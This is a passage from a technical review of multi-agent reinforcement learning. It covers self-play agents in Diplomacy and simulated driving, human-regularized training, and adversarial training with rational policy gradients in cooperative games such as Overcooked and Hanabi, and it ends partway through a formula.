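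Lee and colleagues checked each competing method against its published results before entering it in the tournament. LOQA passed in only one of three runs with its published settings, and Advantage Alignment passed in none of six, so the researchers excluded both. This avoided unfair comparisons with faulty implementations, but it also removed two recent methods designed to reward reciprocity. The researchers kept SHAPER even though it fell slightly short of its target in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its score in that game may be too low.

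The Coin Game provides little evidence about learned shaping. It has too many situations to adjust one by one, so DUOS used a simpler rule. The rule multiplied an ordinary policy-gradient update, which makes actions more likely if they led to good results, by a number between -1 and 1. This multiplier could depend on which coins the players had last collected, but DUOS learned to set it to almost exactly 1 every time. DUOS therefore came third of five using what was in effect ordinary policy-gradient learning. Khan and colleagues had already found the game to be a poor test of shaping.

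## Self-play at scale in Diplomacy and in driving

The games in the DUOS tournament had two players, and most had only two actions. Researchers have also tried self-play in two much larger settings, the board game Diplomacy and simulated driving, where an agent has to interact with many others whose habits it may not know. Agents trained by self-play alone did badly among unfamiliar players in Diplomacy, but an agent trained by self-play set records on outside benchmarks in driving.

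### DORA in two-player and seven-player Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. In a draw, a common rule scores players in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold. All players write orders for their units and then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or support a neighbouring unit. A lone unit can't usually dislodge a defender, so players need each other's support. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

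The scores always add up to 100%, but the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to seven players.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, far too many to compare. DORA therefore uses one neural network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate the players' final scores from a position. On each turn, it goes through these steps:

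1. The first network proposes a short list of combinations for every player.
2. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium of a one-turn game limited to these lists, using the second network to score the resulting positions.
3. It changes the orders of a few neighbouring units to create new combinations. If one would do clearly better against the equilibrium, DORA adds it to the list and computes the equilibrium again.
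4. It plays the equilibrium strategy, and both networks learn from the result.

Step 3 resembles PSRO, but it adds orders for a single turn rather than whole strategies.

DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player variant, France against Austria. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. An opponent trained to exploit DORA won at least 85% of the time, so DORA had not found an exact equilibrium. The human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games, but they did not find a comparable weakness.

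The researchers tested agents in the seven-player game by putting one copy of an agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the others would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, imitates human play and looks one turn ahead. The human-initialized agent was trained much like DORA, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept proposing human-like orders throughout training.

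| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialized agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialized agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below an equal share among SearchBots, but SearchBot scored almost nothing among DORAs. Which agent is stronger therefore depends on who else is playing. The human-initialized agent easily beat six SearchBots, but it also failed among DORAs.

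The researchers then trained DORA again with a different random seed. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% against six copies from the second, and one copy from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs probably reach different equilibria, each with its own conventions. Lack of skill can't explain these scores, since both runs used the same method.

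Suppose two allies want to attack a defended location. One can attack while the other supports, or they can swap roles. As in Bach or Stravinsky, agents from different training runs may have learned different plans. If both attack or both support, the attack fails.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

Self-play can gradually replace human conventions, even in an agent that starts from human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how well agents predicted human moves during training. Both DORA and an agent that started from human play moved further from human play as training progressed.

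Their remedy, human-regularized learning, subtracts a penalty from the payoff when the agent departs from a model of human play. If $\pi$ is the agent's strategy, $\tau$ is the human model and $u$ is the ordinary payoff, the agent maximizes

$$u(\pi) - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The sum is called the KL divergence. It is zero when the two strategies are identical and grows when the agent often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' strategies are fixed and action $a$ has an expected payoff of $Q(a)$, the best strategy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

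$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

For example, suppose people choose one action 90% of the time, with an average score of 0.20, and another 10% of the time, with an average score of 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the agent chooses the rarer action about 15% of the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, it does so 94% of the time. But if people chose that action only once in 1,000 times, the agent would choose it only 13% of the time even with $\lambda$ at 0.01. The penalty therefore lets an agent correct common human mistakes but makes it unlikely to try moves that people rarely make.

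The researchers used this method to train an agent called Diplodocus. When it plans a move, it assumes players have different values of $\lambda$, from 0.0001 to 0.1 on most turns, so some follow human habits closely and others mainly pursue a high score. Diplodocus chooses its own move with $\lambda$ at 0.0001. This lets it predict human-like behaviour without imitating human mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. DORA and BRBot also took part. BRBot had learned a best response to a model that imitates people. The ranks below cover everyone who played at least five games and adjust for the strength of opponents and starting positions. The last column comes from a separate test against a varied group of other agents.

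| Agent | Average score with people | Rank among 43 | Average score with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

The standard errors in the tournament were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the results don't establish that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people, though its lead over DORA is much clearer. BRBot's result suggests that most of the gain with people came from training against a model of human play. The penalty seems to have mattered more in games with varied agents, where Diplodocus led BRBot by at least 10 points. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as among those they would most like to cooperate with.

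Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, extended this approach to the version of Diplomacy in which players exchange messages. It combined human-regularized planning with a language model that generated its negotiation messages in English. In 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero's average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

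### Driving without human examples

Traffic is usually a general-sum game because drivers compete for space but all want to avoid a crash. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving agent at Apple without recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, all controlled by one neural network. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

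One network controlled all the road users, but their behaviour varied. They ranged in length from 0.8 to 7 metres, so some were as small and agile as a pedestrian and others as large as a van. They also differed in top speed and in how sharply they responded to the controls. The researchers trained the network on eight maps, which they stretched, skewed and reflected to make 128 versions. They randomized the timing of traffic lights and switched some off.

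Each road user earned points for reaching its goals and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light, driving uncomfortably, and driving in the wrong direction. The researchers also drew the weights of most of these terms at random for each road user. In a collision at 10 metres per second, the least cautious drivers lost 1 point, the same as they earned for reaching a goal, while the most cautious lost 4. The network received the weights of the road user it was controlling but not those of the others, so it could not rely on the driver ahead being careful.

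To make drivers more defensive, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also gave some road users faults. Up to 5% sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The network was not trained on these road users' experience, but it had to learn to cope with them.

After training, the researchers chose weights that produce careful driving and tested the agent on three outside benchmarks without further training. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the CARLA figure is an average over three sets of routes:

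| Benchmark | Gigaflow agent | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The earlier systems had been trained or designed for a particular benchmark. In Waymax, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that the agent could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a car controlled by the benchmark caused the collision, or the scenario began with vehicles or people already overlapping.

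The other cars in these tests did not react as people would, although the paper describes some of the tests as driving among people. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios begin with recorded traffic, but the other cars are then controlled by versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. CARLA's cars also follow rules. The results therefore show that the agent can drive among traffic it did not train with, but most of that traffic was fairly predictable.

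The agent also drove with copies of itself, all set to drive carefully, and averaged 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is loose because the simulation included no other kinds of driver and had less random disturbance than training did.

### Driving among unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested self-play more strictly by varying the traffic. They trained an agent with a simple reward, without Gigaflow's random weights, and gave it 1,000 difficult scenarios. The agent scored zero if it caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal, and otherwise up to 100 depending on how well it drove. The table compares it with PDM, a rule-based system:

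| Other traffic | Self-play agent | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play agent | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Recorded human drivers | 38.8 | 20.6 |
| A second self-play agent, normal style | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| A second self-play agent, cautious style | 44.3 | 16.5 |

The self-play agent's score fell by 35% between the self-play traffic and the recorded drivers, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to its training partners. But the score of PDM, which did not learn by self-play, also fell, by 29%. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, PDM's score fell by 15% and the self-play agent's by 17%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from harder traffic, for example because recorded drivers follow their old paths whatever the agent does.

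The second self-play agent was a separate network trained with varied rewards, so pairing it with the first is the closest equivalent in driving to the test between two DORA runs. When the second agent drove in its normal style, the first agent's score fell by 9%, whereas DORA's fell by about half in one direction and by more than three quarters in the other.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used ideas similar to Gigaflow's to train agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, but its agents scored lower than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play encourages this reliance because a copy of a cooperative driver will usually make way.

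Gigaflow also receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car must estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to driving from images and reports that the learned behaviour carried over to real-world observations after a small adjustment to the agent's perception.

### Adding a little human driving

Human-regularized learning can also make driving agents easier to share the road with. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a very simple reward of 1 for reaching the destination and -1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a model to imitate a small sample of human driving, then penalized the self-play agent for departing from it. They tested the agents in 10,000 nine-second scenarios:

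| Training | At-fault collisions with recorded drivers | Left the road | Collisions with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The human data also made collisions less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour was 23% without the data and 2% with it. Regularized agents left more space and gave way at junctions, while unregularized agents rushed to their destinations and swerved around recorded cars.

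However, the agents trained with human data left the road more often. In recorded traffic, the collision and off-road rates add up to 2.7% for self-play alone and 2.1% with 30 minutes of human driving, a much smaller improvement than in the collision rate alone. In the 200 hardest scenarios, regularized agents still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Some of these collisions may have been impossible to avoid, because recorded drivers can't get out of the way.

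The KL penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplodocus, with the human model and the agent changing places:

$$D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

If people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, an agent that always goes left receives a penalty of only $\lambda \log 2$ under the Diplodocus formula. Under the driving formula, the penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of going right approaches zero. The driving formula therefore penalizes the agent for dropping any option that people use, while the Diplodocus formula mainly penalizes it for choosing options that people don't use.

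Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly against recorded drivers. These agents collided in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios with recorded traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenarios with copies of themselves. Recorded drivers don't react to the agent, so an agent trained only with them can't learn how others respond. Regularized self-play lets the agent learn this while keeping it close to human habits.

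*SPACeR* (2025) applies the same idea with more human data, using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues' results suggest that a much smaller model may be enough, at least for avoiding collisions with recorded traffic.

### When self-play should carry over

MacQueen and Wright identify two conditions under which self-play should produce a strategy that holds up against new opponents, even with more than two players. The first is that the game is close to a constant-sum polymatrix game, which splits into separate two-player games, each with a fixed total payoff. Each player chooses one action, uses it in all of its two-player games, and receives the sum of the payoffs.

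The second condition is subgame stability. When the players are in equilibrium in the whole game, no player should be able to gain much in any one of the two-player games by switching, ignoring what the switch would cost it in the others. Let $\gamma$ be the most that anyone could gain this way, $n$ the number of players, and $\delta$ the largest difference between the real payoffs and those of the nearest polymatrix game. If stability also holds for strategies that are only close to equilibrium, a self-play strategy can lose at most

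$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

compared with what it earns with its training partners. In a game with a fixed total, an opponent can hurt the player only by as much as it gains itself. Stability limits that gain to $\gamma$, and there are $n-1$ opponents. The last term allows for the difference between the real game and the polymatrix one.

MacQueen and Wright use a three-player game to show why stability matters. Anna can relax or defend, while Ben and Carl can each attack Anna or each other. An attack on Anna takes 1 point from her if she is relaxing and does nothing if she is defending. If Ben attacks Carl while Carl is attacking Anna, Ben takes 1 point from Carl, and vice versa. If Ben and Carl attack each other, neither gains.

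Suppose Anna relaxes while Ben and Carl attack each other. Everyone gets 0, and this is an equilibrium. Ben could take 1 point from Anna by attacking her, but he would lose 1 to Carl. But in his separate game with Anna, he would gain 1, so $\gamma$ is 1. If Anna meets two new players who both attack her, she loses 2 points, exactly the limit of $(3-1) \times 1$. She could have avoided this by defending, but defending also earned 0 in self-play training, so she had no reason to prefer it.

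The conditions held well in a small three-player poker game. Over 30 runs, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ 0.004 around the strategies that self-play learned, which gives a limit of 0.026. The largest losses against other self-play strategies were, on average, less than half of what the formula allowed. MacQueen and Wright suggest that something similar explains why self-play works in full-scale multiplayer poker. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play agents depend heavily on their partners' conventions.

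MacQueen and Wright did not analyse Diplomacy or driving, but simplified cases suggest how far each is from meeting the conditions. In Diplomacy, suppose that a defender loses a location worth 1 only if two neighbours attack it together. The loss then can't be the sum of a separate loss from each neighbour. The closest sum is wrong by 1/4 in at least one case, so $2\delta$ is at least 1/2. Even with perfect stability, the defender could therefore lose half the location's value without violating the guarantee.

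The guarantee is even weaker for driving. Suppose that two drivers each lose 10 in a crash and nothing otherwise. Their payoffs add up to either -20 or 0, but in a constant-sum game the total must always be the same. The best choice of total is -10, which changes each driver's payoff by 5. Then $2\delta$ is 10, the full loss from a crash, so the guarantee offers no protection. MacQueen and Wright's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for self-play to carry over to new opponents, and they do not explain why it has worked better in driving than in Diplomacy.

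### Rotating partners in a mixed team

A small study suggests that self-play does not always need the kind of variety that Gigaflow's road users provide. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, used a cooperative game in which two drones chase moving targets that two observers help them find. In the basic method, IPPO, each team member learned separately alongside the same teammates. In the other method, each role had three agents that used different learning algorithms, and the line-up changed at random between episodes.

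LeRoy and Kolb then replaced one team member with an agent trained with a different algorithm. The IPPO team averaged 129.4 points, about the same as the 125.1 it earned with its usual teammates. The team trained with rotating partners averaged 174.5, but LeRoy and Kolb concluded the difference was not statistically significant because scores varied widely between episodes. The rotating method also needed three times as many training steps in total.

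The evidence that rotation doesn't help is weak. The standard deviations of 153.7 and 180.3 describe single episodes, and the precision of an average also depends on how many episodes it covers. The difference of 45 points would be just under two standard errors with 100 independent episodes per method, and almost four with 400. The finding that IPPO lost nothing when its partner changed is stronger, but the test covered only one new kind of partner in a game without conflicting interests.

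### Why driving was more forgiving

No experiment has isolated the reason for the difference between Diplomacy and driving, so any explanation is partly inference. One likely factor is that drivers can correct misunderstandings as they go. A Gigaflow agent sees the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses a new action several times a second, so it can brake if another car unexpectedly pulls out. In Diplomacy, players reveal their orders simultaneously, so they have to predict what the others will do, and an attack fails if the expected support does not come. This makes shared conventions more important. Conventions may also matter less in LeRoy and Kolb's game, where a drone can infer much of what it needs to do from the positions of the targets.

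Gigaflow's designers built many road conventions into the reward, so its agents didn't have to invent rules for which side to drive on or when to stop at a red light. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in that reward, so Gigaflow relied on human knowledge of how to drive even though it used no human driving data. Their own agents trained without such terms and drove much more aggressively until the researchers added human examples. DORA was rewarded only for its score, so it had no incentive to adopt human conventions.

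The players' interests also differ between driving and Diplomacy. Two drivers both lose in a crash, so even a stranger has a reason to prevent one. In Diplomacy, six players who understand each other can profit when the seventh fails. Drivers' shared interest in avoiding crashes may also explain why MacQueen and Wright's guarantee is so pessimistic for driving, since it allows for opponents who would crash on purpose, which few drivers would do.

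Variety in training probably helped Gigaflow handle careless drivers, but it may not be the main reason for the difference. The self-play agent in Distelzweig and colleagues' tests trained without varied rewards and still drove fairly well with a separately trained agent. Varying the rewards in Diplomacy might not help much, because players with different goals could still agree on conventions that people don't use.

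Part of the difference may also come from how the agents were tested. DORA and Diplodocus played against people who could respond to them and take advantage of their mistakes. The driving agents were tested against simple rule-based drivers, recorded driving and other trained agents, mostly in scenarios lasting a few seconds. A closer comparison would put the driving agents in a simulator with human drivers who could react to them and learn their habits.

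## Adversarial training that does not reward self-sabotage

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested self-play agents with people who could react to them. They played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. Both cooks get the same score, so their interests never conflict.

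One agent learned by self-play, another trained in a population of three agents, and a third trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. Each of 60 people played with one of these agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people weren't trying to cooperate. With the uncooperative games included, its lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

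In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if both cooks would walk clockwise during one part of the task and counterclockwise during another. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

### How an adversary learns to ruin the game

In a zero-sum game, self-play tends to correct weaknesses like these because an opponent that finds one gains by exploiting it, and the agent keeps losing until it learns a better response. In a cooperative game, a copy that exposed its partner's weakness would lower its own score, so it learns to avoid exposing it. Exploiters like those trained against DUOS would not help, because they maximize their own payoffs and would learn to walk in the expected direction.

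Adversarial training gives one agent, the adversary, the explicit goal of minimizing the payoff of another, the victim, which learns to maximize it. In a zero-sum game, this goal is the same as maximizing the adversary's own payoff. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use a small cooperative game to show what happens when the players' interests overlap. The victim chooses the row, the adversary chooses the column, and both receive the number shown:

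| Cooperative game | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | -1 |

The adversary always plays E, so both players lose 1 whatever the victim does. The victim learns nothing because A and B are equally bad against E. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that the training goal leads an agent to act against its own interests in the underlying game.

### Only rational adversaries

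Their remedy, rationality-preserving policy optimization, lets the adversary pursue any goal $O_i$ but restricts which strategies it may use. Its strategy $\pi_i$ must be a best response to at least one strategy $\pi'_{-i}$ that the other players could use:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in BR(\pi'_{-i}) \ \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

E is never a best response, because C and D both earn the adversary more whether the victim plays A or B. D is a best response to B, so the adversary may play D against a victim who always plays A. The victim then gets 0, but it can now improve by playing B more often. If it plays A and B equally often, it averages 0.5 against every rational adversary, and no other mixture guarantees as much.

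A victim that mixes equally is robust, but it also averages only 0.5 with a friendly partner who always plays C, when it could have earned 1. In a longer game, an agent could avoid some of this loss by watching its partner and adapting.

In a zero-sum game, the restriction changes nothing, because the adversary's most harmful strategy is already a best response to the victim.

### The rational policy gradient

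Checking whether a strategy is a best response to at least one possible partner would be impractical in a large game. The rational policy gradient (RPG) avoids this check by giving each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary plays with its manipulator in a separate copy of the game and tries only to maximize its own payoff there. The manipulator pursues the adversarial goal, but it can do so only by changing what the adversary learns.

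In the small game, the manipulator takes the victim's place. If the real victim plays A, the manipulator plays B, and the adversary learns to respond with D. When the adversary later plays the real victim, both get 0. The manipulator can't train the adversary to play E, because E never benefits the adversary.

Each update goes through these steps:

1. RPG makes a temporary copy of each adversary.
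2. The copy plays with its manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher payoff.
3. The updated copies play the original game with the agents they are meant to challenge.
4. RPG works out how a change in the manipulator's strategy would have altered the copy's learning, and therefore the result in step 3. It adjusts the manipulator to serve the adversarial goal.
5. The real adversary takes one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

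If $\theta$ stands for an adversary's parameters, $\theta^M$ for its manipulator's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for step sizes, the main updates are

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,U(\theta, \theta^M), \qquad \theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta^M}\,O(\theta').$$

The second gradient exists because $\theta'$ depends on $\theta^M$. This is opponent shaping, as in LOLA, but here the researchers don't have to guess how an unfamiliar opponent learns, because they control every agent. They discard the manipulators after training.

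An adversary that has trained only with its manipulator may behave erratically with other agents, and the manipulator could exploit this to produce low scores. RPG therefore adds partner-play, a small amount of practice with the agents the adversary will face in step 3. Partner-play usually has a weight of 5% to 20%. If the weight is too high, the manipulator loses its influence.

Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to extend five methods:

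| Method | Adversarial goal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial policy | Minimize the payoff of a fixed victim | Find weaknesses |
| Adversarial training | Minimize the payoff of a victim that is still learning | Train a robust agent |
| PAIRED | Maximize the gap between what a second learner and the victim earn with the adversary | Train a robust agent |
| PAIRED-Attack | The same, with a fixed victim | Find weaknesses |
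| Adversarial diversity | Make agents do well with their own copies and badly with each other | Find varied strategies and train robust agents |

PAIRED rewards the adversary for the gap between the second learner's return and the victim's, which is a form of regret. An adversary that ruins the game for both learners creates no gap. Without RPG, however, it can still learn to cooperate with the second learner and sabotage only the victim.

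### Strategies that only look different

Adversarial diversity builds a population of varied partners by rewarding agents for scoring high in self-play and low in cross-play. Two agents that follow incompatible conventions will score badly together, but so will two agents that recognize each other as strangers and stop cooperating.

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about which cards to play. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu et al., 2023) measured self-sabotage in this game by counting how often an agent played a card it knew was useless. Agents trained with a basic version of adversarial diversity did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game with the partners they had trained to differ from. The paper's own method, ADVERSITY, hides from the agent whether it is playing with its copy. Agents trained this way played such cards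 at most 0.1 times per game.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a trick called a handshake. In a cooking game, one cook puts a plate in an odd place, and a copy of that cook knows to pick it up. If the plate stays there, the first cook sabotages the game. The paper's method, CoMeDi, starts some training games with a mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play and then rewards only cooperation, so a missed handshake no longer shows that sabotage will be rewarded.

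Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity isn't enough, using another cooperative game:

| Cooperative game | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | -1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | -1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The sensible pair of conventions is A with C and B with F. Each earns 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. A with D and B with E each earn 0.9 in self-play and -1 in cross-play. When cross-play reward is subtracted with a weight of 0.25, as in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, the sensible pair scores 1 per convention and the sabotaging pair scores $0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15$. Sabotage scores higher even though the game lasts one round and the agents cannot recognize their partners. RPG rules it out because D always earns less than C, and E always earns less than F.

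### Reading a cross-play grid

A cross-play grid shows how well every agent in a collection does with every other. Each row and each column stands for one agent, and each square gives the average score when those two play together. The diagonal shows self-play. These two rows come from the Hanabi grids of Cui and colleagues, where a perfect score is 25. Both agents had trained to be incompatible with Rank Bot, which prefers to give hints about card numbers:

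| Agent | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot | OBL | Its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial diversity | 0.00 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 23.70 |
| ADVERSITY | 2.21 | 19.84 | 9.95 | 20.57 | 24.33 |

The ADVERSITY agent and the basic agent both score well with copies of themselves and badly with Rank Bot. But the ADVERSITY agent works well with Color Bot, which prefers hints about colours, and with OBL, an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. It does moderately well with Clone Bot, which imitates people. The basic agent fails with all three, which suggests that it is sabotaging games rather than playing in a different style.

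Lauffer and colleagues' grids have 30 rows: ten for self-play agents, half of which received a larger bonus for acting randomly during training, ten for agents from adversarial diversity, and ten for agents from its RPG version, AD-RPG. A bright block around part of the diagonal means that separate runs of one method work well together. This may be only because they all learned the same habit, so the squares outside the block are a better test of how well an agent plays with unfamiliar agents.

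### Results in Overcooked, Hanabi and STORM

In Cramped Room, the smallest Overcooked kitchen, the methods designed to find varied strategies scored as follows:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

The first two methods seem to have found very different strategies, but in cross-play their agents just blocked the plate dispenser. AD-RPG agents worked together perfectly. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little real variety.

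Their own attack on a self-play agent in the same kitchen suggests otherwise. The agent expected both cooks to pass each other clockwise, and RPG found an adversary that went counterclockwise, which cut the score from 240 to 4.6. Either direction is reasonable, but the two are incompatible. People had much the same problem with self-play agents in 2019. In an earlier draft, Lauffer and colleagues report that only two of five attacks succeeded, and that the other successful attack cut the score to 15.1.

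In Forced Coordination, one cook must pass ingredients to the other. The two groups of self-play agents could not work together at all, although agents often did well within their own group. AD-RPG agents in the receiving role did almost perfectly with any partner. Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring are more complicated kitchens that allow several strategies. In these, agents from separate self-play runs scored very low together, while agents from separate AD-RPG runs did much better.

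The advantage was smaller in Hanabi, which the researchers reduced from five colours to three or four. According to the project page by Lauffer and colleagues, AD-RPG did about as well as the best alternative or better. Giving self-play agents a larger bonus for randomness also raised their cross-play scores considerably, perhaps because it led them to similar strategies.

STORM is a grid game in which two agents collect red and green coins and earn a reward if they meet with matching colours. AD-RPG produced one agent that preferred red and another that preferred green. When paired, each began with its usual colour, but they responded to the mismatch by collecting a matching coin. CoMeDi's cross-play score fell to zero. When the researchers added a square that penalised both players 0.1 per step, CoMeDi agents deliberately moved onto it in cross-play, while AD-RPG agents avoided it.

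### How well the attacks work

In another version of STORM, the agents could not see each other, so they could not adapt to their partners. Lauffer and colleagues trained victims in several ways and then attacked the finished agents. Ordinary adversarial policies reduced every score to zero by collecting no coins. The RPG attacks were more informative:

| Victim's training | Score in training | After attack on payoff | After attack on regret |
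|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PAIRED without RPG | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

PAIRED with RPG produced the most robust agent, with only a slightly lower training score. AD-RPG was hardly more robust than self-play here, so its success in Overcooked may depend on the agent being able to watch its partner.

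The table also shows that an attack can miss a weakness, so a high score after an RPG attack may mean only that the manipulator failed to find one. Both attacks search for rational adversaries, and the attack on payoff tries directly to minimize the victim's score. It should therefore have found a partner at least as harmful as the one that held the self-play agent to 0.16, but it left the agent with 0.96.

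The shaping step is the likely cause. Its gradients come from sampled games and vary widely, so RPG needs large batches of games and careful tuning. In STORM, the manipulators' learning rate was 80 times that of the agents they influenced. With poor settings, a manipulator could collapse and earn almost nothing. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that RPG converges to rational strategies.

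Adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as self-play because it trains two agents, and AD-RPG takes about three times as long again. The overhead grows with the number of agents but not with the size of the game, though the experiments used only two players and fairly small games. Each run took at most 24 hours on one GPU.

### Is "rational for some partner" the right test?

The rationality requirement does not rule out every handshake. A best response must earn the maximum with some partner, but it can do anything in situations that never arise with that partner. Suppose two cooks both demand the plate signal and sabotage the game without it. Giving the signal is then a best response, so the sabotage never happens between them. The same strategy wrecks a game with a stranger who doesn't give the signal. Partner-play makes this less likely in practice because the adversary also practises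 with its actual partners.

*ROTATE* (2025) found a related problem with training partners to maximize regret over whole games. In more than a third of the possible situations in a small test game, a partner trained this way almost always chose sabotage. ROTATE's own training objective nearly eliminated this behaviour.

The requirement also leaves out many real partners. People make mistakes, and some of Carroll and colleagues' participants deliberately got in the agent's way to see what would happen. Other people may have goals that the score does not capture. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. If onion soup always scored higher, making only tomato soup would not be a best response to any partner.

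Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restrict the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce. They first train the model to generate the behaviour of cooperative partners, then freeze it. The adversary looks for partners that do well with their own copies but badly with the agent. When the adversary instead minimized the score, it often chose partners that stood still in a corner. In a study with 40 people, the agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in one complex kitchen but showed no significant improvement in another. The method can prepare an agent only for the kinds of partner the frozen model can generate.

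Another approach prepares agents for small departures from their partners' usual behaviour, whether or not they are rational. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, have an agent with strategy $x$ maximize

$$\min_p \left[ U(x,p) + \frac{1}{\tau} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, y) \right],$$

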